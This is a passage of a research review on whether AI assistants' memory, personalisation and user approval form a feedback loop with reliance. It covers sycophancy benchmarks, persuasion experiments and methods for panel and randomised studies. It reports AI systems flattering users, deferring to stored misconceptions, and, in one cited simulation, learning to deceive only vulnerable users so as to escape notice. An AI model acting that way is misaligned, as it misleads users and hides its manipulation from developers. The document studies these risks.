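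Strong prior opinions might make tailoring less effective, but Salvi and colleagues' study can't show that they do. The tailored GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was no longer significant on topics where people held strong opinions, but the estimate was still a 64% increase in the odds, with a margin of error from −15% to +216%. In the Harborview experiment, contextualisation didn't help even though nobody had a prior opinion, so the absence of strong opinions is evidently not enough to make tailoring work.

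A more promising explanation is that tailoring helps when it improves the advice and does little when it only changes the presentation. A chatbot that knows when Denise visits her father can suggest a time for a job interview that she can make, but knowing that she keeps books for a bakery doesn't give it a better argument about flood barriers. The advice-following trial fits this explanation. So does an experiment by Yang and others, cited in *Personalized to Persuade*, in which explanations based on people's own criteria increased agreement with an AI in two of three tasks. However, no study in the table directly compared the two kinds of tailoring.

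### Strong influence without tailoring or a track record

Personalisation had a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but the chatbots were persuasive without it. People talked for an average of nine minutes to a chatbot they had no history with. When it was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, their opinions ended up 8.3 points closer to its position, on a 100-point scale, than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Instructions to emphasise facts and evidence raised this difference to 10.6 points. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, about eight times the average effect of personalisation.

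More informative conversations were generally more persuasive, and each additional factual claim added about 0.3 points. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A user who takes a lot of detail as a sign of competence could therefore trust a chatbot more when it has become less reliable.

These chatbots were instructed to persuade, which everyday assistants usually aren't, so the figures show what such systems can do rather than what they normally do. Still, an assistant could influence Denise considerably in her first week, before it knew anything about her or she had much reason to trust it. Switching off its memory would probably leave most of that influence in place. If its influence grew over the following months, the most likely reason, on present evidence, would be that she was bringing it more decisions.

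## How reliance gives the system more to work with, and users' approval shapes it

Each time Denise brings a decision to her assistant, she also reveals something about herself. Her reliance creates a feedback loop only if it changes how the assistant responds to her later. Most directly, the system can store what she reveals and tailor its replies to it. Less directly, she might stop asking other people, so that fewer of them contradict the assistant, or its developer might train later versions to give the kind of reply that users like her approved of.

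### What people reveal and what the system keeps

People may reveal more to an assistant that remembers them, as the automated disclosure counts in the Google DeepMind trial suggested. A system can also learn more about someone because she uses it more often, even if she is no more open than before.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users requested copies of their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for research. The records contained 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations with 65 of the users. In those conversations, about one message in eleven led ChatGPT to store something.

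ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detectable request from the user. The researchers looked for requests by searching the messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". The true share may be somewhat lower, because the search would have missed requests in other words. The search terms that the paper lists are English, while 60% of the users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

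Most of the memories (84%) came directly from what the user had said. About half (52%) contained psychological information, such as emotions, goals or beliefs. One recorded that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions. About 7% contained information that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, and 54% of the people with memories had at least one such memory. OpenAI's stated policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on the GDPR categories only 74% of the time.

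The product's memory feature has changed since Dash and colleagues studied it. The 96% figure doesn't apply to the newer version, because a summary that updates itself has no separate entries for a user to request.

The donated records are direct evidence that using ChatGPT leaves information behind. They don't show whether the memories changed later replies, or whether anyone relied on ChatGPT more as a result. The old feature also didn't capture everything people revealed. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's choice of memories and found that extracting one from every message would have exposed even more sensitive information.

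### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

What the system stores could improve its advice, but it could also give the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls the second outcome memory-induced sycophancy. Ordinary sycophancy usually starts with an opinion in the user's current message, whereas this kind starts with one from an earlier conversation, which the current question may not mention. *PersistBench* (2026) restricts the term to questions that should get a neutral, factual answer whatever the user believes. The assistant would meet that definition if it told Denise that vitamins speed up recovery from surgery because she had once said so, but not if it planned the payroll around hospital visiting hours.

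Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested for this with 598 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short chat in which a user voiced the misconception and an assistant replied. Finally, the researchers put the question to the model under test in one of three ways: with no earlier chat, with the whole chat, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They used three such systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which developers can add to their own products. The sycophancy rate was

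questions on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer / questions it got right with no earlier chat.

When given the whole chat, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer on 5.7% of the moral questions it had otherwise got right. When given extracted notes instead, it switched on 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep). Its accuracy with Mem0 fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, on questions where guessing would score 50%. The effect was far smaller in science and medicine, where the rates were 1.1% with the whole chat and 2.6% to 3.7% with the notes. The other four models in the study also became more sycophantic with memory.

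The notes seem to have included the user's opinion but not the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the chat had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake, presumably because the notes then included the admission.

The wording around the notes also mattered. Bensal and colleagues tried each kind of content with a minimal prompt and with the prompt they normally used to present memories. The sycophancy rates on moral questions were:

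| Content | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the chat with notes added 15 percentage points under the minimal prompt, while presenting the same chat as a set of memories added 9. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Much of the problem therefore comes from how these systems take notes rather than from memory itself. The models also gave weight to stored opinions that were true. When the user had been right and the model wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to the right moral answer about 87% of the time.

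Every chat in this test contained a misconception about the question that came later, so the results show how a stored opinion can affect an answer when it is relevant, but not how often stored opinions are relevant. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real chats instead. For two weeks, 38 American students took their ordinary questions to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either these chats or a short profile based on them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They had adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases where other members had decided that the writer had. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

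| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles had a larger effect than the full chats on three of the models, although they contained less information. The profiles came with instructions to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that these instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated chats of the same length raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

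GPT-5.1's replies hardly changed with the profiles, whereas the slightly newer GPT-5.2 often deferred to Bensal and colleagues' notes. This is probably because those notes contained an opinion on the matter in question, while a student's profile would rarely include anything about who was right in an invented quarrel. Commercial assistants may behave differently from the models in these tests, because researchers can't access the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the interfaces they use for experiments.

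For there to be a loop, agreement would have to keep rising as the system learned more about the user, not just jump once when the user turned memory on. Jain and colleagues could check this for two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, because the students had rated how well each model could describe them. Agreement about the conflicts was not higher when a model described a student's personality more accurately.

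The results for politics were different. The students read short explanations of policies and rated on a four-point scale how closely each one matched their own views. Access to the chats didn't by itself bring the explanations closer to those views. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the chats, the students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer than when it could infer nothing. This is the best evidence that learning more about a person leads a model to mirror them more, though it covers only two models and one kind of question. Nobody has studied whether the mirroring then leads people to reveal more, as a feedback loop would require.

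### Fewer people to ask

Denise never rang the friend she would normally have talked to about the job offer. The friend might have told her that she was asking for too little money or being unfair to her brother. If Denise consults fewer people, she has fewer chances to discover the assistant's errors, which weakens the balancing loop that those errors create.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) examined this in five studies with 3,075 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They instructed GPT-4o to affirm whatever the user thought. For comparison, they created a neutral version by running the model a second time to remove any validating language from its replies.

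In the first study, people said they wanted much more emotional support and validation from those close to them than from an AI. But in the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic version rated it higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), though not on practical advice. A third study asked what people expected of a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18), and they were more inclined to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

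The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm. People in every group still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with other people.

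People in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the feeling of being understood, so the analysis can't establish that this feeling caused the difference. Because the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, it is also unclear how much of the difference came from sycophancy lowering people's satisfaction and how much from neutral conversations raising it.

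A reinforcing loop should make differences between the groups grow. The difference in where people would take their problems appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time shift. People's sense of being understood did grow over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic chatbot. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so that growth did not depend on personalisation. As in the DeepMind trial, people had a fixed schedule of sessions, so they could not consult the chatbot more as they came to like it.

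Ibrahim and colleagues therefore observed a change in attitudes. They did not observe people going on to consult fewer friends, or the assistant gaining influence as a result, so both of these steps are inferences.

### Why users approve of agreement

Users have some control over how much a chatbot agrees with them, and many choose one that agrees more. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabelled chatbots and picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

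*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, reports how such agreement affects people in a quarrel. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts where a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

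They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how far the sycophantic group differed from the other group.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
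| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So they gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. However, they stated these intentions straight after a conversation, and the experiments didn't track whether anyone returned or apologised.

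Some of the apparent harm may come from comparing flattery with candid replies, rather than from the flattery itself. A reply that tells people they were wrong could make them readier to apologise than no reply would. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with neutrality and found no increase in blame towards the other person and no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. A sycophantic assistant may therefore leave Denise's view of her brother roughly unchanged, whereas a more candid one would have improved it.

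### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The team defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

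A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Denise's conversation would have reality distortion potential if the assistant assured her that her brother was staying away out of spite, which it can't know. It would have value judgment distortion potential if she asked the assistant whether she was a good daughter and took its word for it, and action distortion potential if the assistant wrote her messages to her brother and she sent them unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

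Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. It was also more frequent where the user showed more signs of depending on the assistant, although a single transcript can't show which led to the other. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

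To find out whether users liked these exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion and across subject areas. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, and many of those users expressed regret.

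The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, particularly from the middle of 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The increase would fit a feedback loop, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

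### How training on approval could reward influence

Approval can change an assistant only if the developer uses it in preference tuning. Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply, and then train the assistant towards replies with high predicted ratings. People use and rate the new version, and their ratings go into the next round of tuning.

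Small differences in approval can become large differences in behaviour. In a standard version of this training, the odds of one reply over another change by

new odds = old odds × exp((score of first reply − score of second reply) / β),

where β controls how far training may move the model from where it started. Suppose that 80% of users like being told that a relative is to blame and 70% like a balanced answer, and that the model begins by giving the two equally often. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.7 and β is 0.05, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, and the model blames the relative 88% of the time.

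The calculation doesn't distinguish between the ways a reply can earn its score. The reply might solve the user's problem or flatter them. It might also persuade them, since someone who has come to share the assistant's view will probably think its advice was good. In that case, training directly rewards influence, even if the developer never intended it.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Manipulation of so few users would barely affect an average over all users, and a developer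 who checked 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable one. Memory could make such people easier to identify, but this is an inference from the simulation.

Developers don't usually train on raw approval alone, and a preference model can weaken the incentive. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N imitates stronger training.

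Suppose that half of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering and that a preference model selects one of eight sampled replies (N = 8). If it always avoided disempowering replies, it would select one only when all eight were disempowering, which happens 0.4% of the time. If it always favoured them, it would select one 99.6% of the time, and if it were indifferent, 50% of the time. The real preference model was closest to indifferent, since raising N didn't change the disempowering share much. It didn't reward these replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

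The closest anyone has come to observing the whole process was in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

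It also shows a balancing loop. The flattery was so blatant that users complained, and the company reversed it. A slower drift, or one that affected only a small group of users, would probably attract fewer complaints.

Unlike the other two paths, this one affects other users, because the ratings alter a shared model. Denise's assistant may become more agreeable because of what strangers liked months earlier. Switching off her memory feature would not prevent this.

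### Approval as a sign of help, or of a wish to defer

High approval may simply mean that the assistant helped. A conversation that could distort someone's actions can still go well. If Denise is exhausted from hospital visits and the assistant drafts a tactful message to her brother, she may send it unchanged, mean every word and give it a thumbs up. If she did this regularly, Sharma and colleagues would count the pattern as a risk, even though it might have done no harm.

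People may also have good reasons to want to hand over decisions, as when patients defer to doctors. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself, and acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A developer who trained an assistant to refuse such requests to protect users' autonomy would be overriding what those users want.

Whether a user's wish to defer is considered depends partly on whether they still hold it after seeing the results. The ratings give some evidence of this for actions, because approval dropped where users came to regret what they had done. They give much less evidence for beliefs, because approval stayed high among people who had apparently accepted something false. Denise can make an informed decision to let the assistant write to her brother, but if it misleads her about why he hasn't visited, she has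 no reason to withhold approval until she finds out.

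## Detecting a loop with repeated surveys and experiments

The studies described so far each tested one or two links, in different people and with different assistants, so their combined results don't show that the links form a loop. To show that, researchers would need to find every link in the same people, observe the changes in the right order (with trust rising before reliance), and show that cutting one link weakens the others. For example, if Denise's assistant stopped learning from what she told it, her trust in it and her use of it should end up lower than if it had kept learning.

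Several other processes can look like a loop in data collected over time. Some people are keen on technology, so they trust an assistant more, use it more and tell it more throughout the year. An outside event can raise trust and use together, as may have happened when Denise's father was ill. A developer may release a better model, after which everyone trusts the assistant more and asks it more. Dissatisfied users may also leave, which can raise average trust without anyone's trust changing. Suppose 60 users rate their trust at 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 4, an average of 6.4. If half of the second group leave, the average among those who remain rises to 7.

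### The cross-lagged panel model

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people on several occasions, or waves. Researchers who look for mutual effects in such data have mostly used the cross-lagged panel model, which Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, sets out as two equations. For trust and reliance they are:

trust now = a₁ + b₁ × earlier trust + c₁ × earlier reliance + error

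reliance now = a₂ + b₂ × earlier reliance + c₂ × earlier trust + error

Here "earlier" means one wave before. The b terms measure how much of each variable carries over from wave to wave, and the c terms are the cross-effects. For example, among people who relied on the assistant equally at the last wave, c₂ estimates how much more the trusting ones rely on it now. If c₁ and c₂ are both positive, trust and reliance seem to reinforce each other.

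They can both be positive when there is no loop at all. Imagine that everyone has a fixed level of enthusiasm for technology, and that each trust score and each reliance score is half enthusiasm and half random noise. Nothing in one survey affects the next. Because enthusiasm accounts for half of the variation in every score, any two scores correlate at 0.5, whether they come from the same survey or different ones. If every score has a standard deviation of 1, the coefficients in the reliance equation must satisfy

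b₂ + 0.5c₂ = 0.5

0.5b₂ + c₂ = 0.5

and the only solution is ⅓ for both. The model therefore gives a cross-effect of 0.33 from trust to reliance, and by the same arithmetic 0.33 from reliance to trust. A larger sample would only make the false result more precise.

The mistake arises because earlier reliance is a noisy sign of enthusiasm. When two people have the same reliance score, the one with more trust is probably more enthusiastic. That person will probably report more reliance next time because of their enthusiasm, not their trust.

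Leaving out the carry-over term makes the problem worse. Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, followed 524 Chinese university students for 18 months and found that those who trusted generative AI more at the start had a stronger intention to keep using it at the end, with a coefficient of 0.40. Zhang measured intention at the start too but did not adjust for it, and says that the coefficient should not be read as an effect of trust on change in intention. In the invented example, the same omission would give a coefficient of 0.5.

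### Separating changes within a person

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that removes stable differences between people. It splits each score into three parts:

score = group average at that wave + the person's usual level + the deviation at that wave.

The person's usual level is the random intercept in the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, and the two equations apply only to deviations from it. The model tests whether Denise relies on the assistant more than usual after a month in which she trusted it more than usual. In the enthusiasm example, the deviations are pure noise, so both cross-effects are zero.

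The choice of model often changes the answer. Usami applied both versions to six waves of data on how much smoking 4,671 American adolescents saw in films and how much they smoked. The estimated cross-effects differed between the two versions in size, statistical significance and even direction. Stable differences between people are probably large among AI users too. In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, these differences account for 38% to 47% of the variation in how students used AI feedback, how well they understood feedback and how engaged they were.

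The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of surveys. With only two, researchers can't distinguish a fixed trait from a state that lasts, because both make a person's two scores alike. A third wave helps because a state that fades makes the first and third scores less alike than the first and second, while a fixed trait doesn't. Usami cites a review of 270 studies, 39% of which had only two waves. Random measurement error can also distort the results. A model that allows for it needs at least four waves and may need about ten to give stable estimates.

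The measured effect also depends on the time between waves. In the invented ring from earlier, each variable keeps 80% of its value from one week to the next. If trust raises reliance with a strength of 0.1 a week and reliance does not affect trust in return, the cross-effect over n weeks is n × 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. It would be 0.10 in a weekly survey, 0.20 in a survey every four weeks, and about 0.05 in a survey every four months. Three research teams studying the same people could therefore report a weak effect, a moderate one and almost none because they surveyed at different intervals.

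Subtracting a person's usual level doesn't remove causes that change over time. Denise's father is ill in some months and not in others. If his illness made her lean on the assistant emotionally at once, and take more decisions to it a month later, the rise in reliance would look in the model like an effect of the earlier rise in trust.

Some researchers still defend the original model. Hamaker (2023) reports their argument in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*: many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, which the newer model sets aside. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects this kind of defence, but the objection to the newer model is valid for feedback loops. If Denise's trust and reliance had pushed each other up to a plateau before the first survey, both would now be high and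 steady. The random-intercept model would treat them as part of her usual level and not detect the loop that raised them. This is a reason to start surveying people when they first get an assistant, but not to return to the original model, which can't tell such a plateau from lifelong enthusiasm.

### Panel studies of AI users

Some studies that cover a long period still can't show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that people who used AI companions more had lower wellbeing at follow-up, but it measures their use at follow-up too. As a check, the paper estimates use between the two surveys by combining the first and last measurements, and the association remains. But this estimate adds no information about what happened between the surveys, so unhappy people may have turned to companions rather than the reverse.

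*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), by contrast, separates each person's average from their deviations from it, and finds that people relied more on AI financial advice when they trusted it more than usual (standardised coefficient of 0.53). This is better evidence for the second premise than a comparison between trusting and distrustful people. But the study measured trust and reliance at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

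The clearest application of the random-intercept model to AI is Du and Yu's (2026) *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* They surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature four times in one academic year. When a student's confidence in their creative writing was below its usual level, their reliance on AI for writing tended to be higher than usual at the next survey (−0.28). The effect of reliance on later confidence was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.085, p = 0.07).

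Two negative effects would make a reinforcing loop, because lower confidence would raise reliance and more reliance would lower confidence further. Du and Yu found good evidence only for the effect of confidence on reliance. They calculated that the study had a 53% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the other direction, so they treat the question as open. Causes that change over time are also a problem here. For example, a harsh review from a tutor could damage a student's confidence at once and lead them to use AI for the rest of the term.

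Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months and came closer to finding effects in both directions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that more use was followed by more isolation. That would be a loop, but the survey used a single question to measure isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, and chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

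Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Dropout may also have affected the results, since only 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. The average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year, so the data don't suggest that a loop was still growing in most users.

The study that most closely matches the loop in this report is much smaller. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice assistant that had memory. They talked for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. After each session, students rated how well the assistant remembered and understood them, and how comfortable they felt telling it things. The analysis compared each student's ratings only with that student's own ratings from other sessions. A one-point rise in perceived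 memory predicted a rise of 0.165 points in comfort with disclosure at the next session, and a one-point rise in comfort predicted a rise of 0.268 points in perceived memory.

The second of these results was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers repeated the analysis on deviations from each student's average, but the effect of perceived memory on disclosure remained. The main analysis tested 20 effects and found five that were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

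Taken at face value, the two figures imply a weak loop. A one-point rise in perceived memory would add about 0.04 points (0.165 × 0.268) to perceived memory two sessions later. For the loop gain to reach 1, both ratings would have to keep about 79% of any change from one session to the next. Comfort with disclosure grew by 0.08 points per session over the ten sessions, but perceived memory didn't grow. Everyone had the same memory system, so the study can't show what would have happened without memory. It only shows what happened when people felt remembered, and that feeling partly depended on how much they had enjoyed the previous session.

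### When trust is both a result and a cause

Researchers usually deal with a confounder, a common cause of two things, by comparing people who have the same amount of it. This fails when the confounder is itself part of the loop. Suppose researchers want to know how having memory on for two months affects how often people use an assistant. Users who trust the assistant use it more and are also more likely to leave memory on, so a fair comparison seems to require users with equal trust. But if memory in the first month raised their trust, comparing users with equal trust removes the effect that memory had through trust, which is part of what the researchers want to measure.

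In a hypothetical study of 400 users, a randomly chosen half begin with memory on. After a month, 60% of that half have high trust, compared with 40% of the other half. All users can then choose their own setting, and 75% of the high-trust users have memory on in the second month, compared with 25% of the low-trust users. In that month, high-trust users have 15 conversations a week and low-trust users have 5, whatever their memory setting. Two months of memory therefore raises average use in the second month from 9 conversations a week to 11, entirely by raising trust.

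The table shows the 220 users whose setting was the same in both months.

| Memory in both months | Trust after month 1 | Users | Conversations a week | Weight | Users after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | High | 90 | 15 | 1.33 | 120 |
| On | Low | 20 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Off | High | 20 | 15 | 4 | 80 |
| Off | Low | 90 | 5 | 1.33 | 120 |

A simple comparison gives an average of 13.2 conversations with memory on and 6.8 with it off, so memory seems to add 6.4. Among people with equal trust, the difference is zero. The true effect is 2, so both estimates are wrong.

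A marginal structural model solves the problem by reweighting people instead of holding trust equal. Each user's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone with their level of trust would have chosen the same setting. Low-trust users had a 1 in 4 chance of having memory on in the second month, so each one who did counts as four people, standing in for three who switched it off. After weighting, trust no longer predicts who has memory on in the second month, but the effect of the first month's memory on trust remains. The averages become 11 and 9, which is the right answer.

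Researchers can then fit an equation to the weighted data. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) gives a simple example with two treatment times, which here would be

average use = θ₀ + θ₁ × memory in month 1 + θ₂ × memory in month 2.

In the invented data, θ₁ is 2 and θ₂ is 0. *Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (2025) uses the same approach, adding the effects of two periods, to compare adolescents who always get enough sleep with those who never do.

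Comparing only users with equal trust can also create a false effect. Without memory to help build trust, the people who come to trust an assistant may include unusually many enthusiasts, who would use the assistant a lot anyway. Comparing them with high-trust users whose assistant has memory could then make memory appear to reduce use.

The weights work only if researchers have measured everything that affects both the choice of setting and later use. If Denise keeps memory on because her father is ill, and nobody asked about her family, the weights will be wrong. Each setting must also have some users of every kind. If no trusting user ever switched memory off, there would be nobody to give extra weight to. A user whose choice had a probability of 2% would count as 50 people, so a few unusual users could decide the result. Researchers commonly make the weights less extreme by replacing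 the 1 on top of the fraction with the probability of the choice given only past settings, a method that *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) takes from Robins and others (2000).

No study of AI users seems to have applied this method to trust and use. Companies that run assistants have the best data for it, because they record when each user switches memory on or off. They would also have to ask those users how much they trust the assistant.

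### Assigning personalisation for several weeks

Random assignment avoids the need for weights because users' trust does not affect who gets memory. It identifies the total effect of having memory, including anything that a loop adds. The five-day DeepMind trial and the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues both assigned memory randomly.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. For four weeks, 30 people used a stress-support chatbot that remembered their conversations, and another 30 used one that also had access to their sleep, heart rate and activity from a smart ring. Praise for personalisation was about three times as common in the second group (44% against 14%). But people joined a group partly according to which of two flyers they had answered, and one flyer invited them to try a wearable ring. Those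 who answered that flyer may have been keener on personal technology from the start.

If personalisation started a reinforcing loop, the gap between two randomly assigned groups should widen over the weeks, but it could also widen without one. In the invented ring, a steady push takes weeks to reach its full effect on trust even without feedback, because each week's gain adds to what remains of the previous week's. A memory that holds more each month would also widen the gap by improving the answers.

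Researchers can assign use as well as personalisation. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to use a commercial assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the active group. This is one of the few studies to vary exposure, which the DeepMind trial couldn't do. But the suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the assistant, so some of the attachment was close to what participants had agreed to try. The active group also rated one assigned assistant, whereas the others rated AI in general, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out.

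The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a longer randomised trial, now under way, that follows people for several months of 2026. The project page lists aims but no results. The trial examines whether prolonged use changes what people expect of one another, for example because an assistant seems more knowledgeable or agreeable than a friend. It could therefore test whether assistants make people less inclined to consult friends, but its published aims don't include comparing assistants with and without memory.

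### Randomising repeatedly, and taking memory away

A micro-randomised trial repeatedly assigns the same person to conditions at random. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI, and after every session the system gave them one of four review activities with equal probability. This design lets researchers estimate the immediate effect of each activity, averaged over whatever the students had already done. Because each student experiences several conditions, stable differences between students can't explain the result.

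*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested memory this way. Over four months, 40 people had 1,872 conversations with an AI diary companion. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of seven memory settings, from a short summary of earlier conversations to the complete record. Richer memory improved the model's accuracy on standard memory tests from 20% to 70%, but it made no difference to how satisfied people were. Average satisfaction with each setting was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone.

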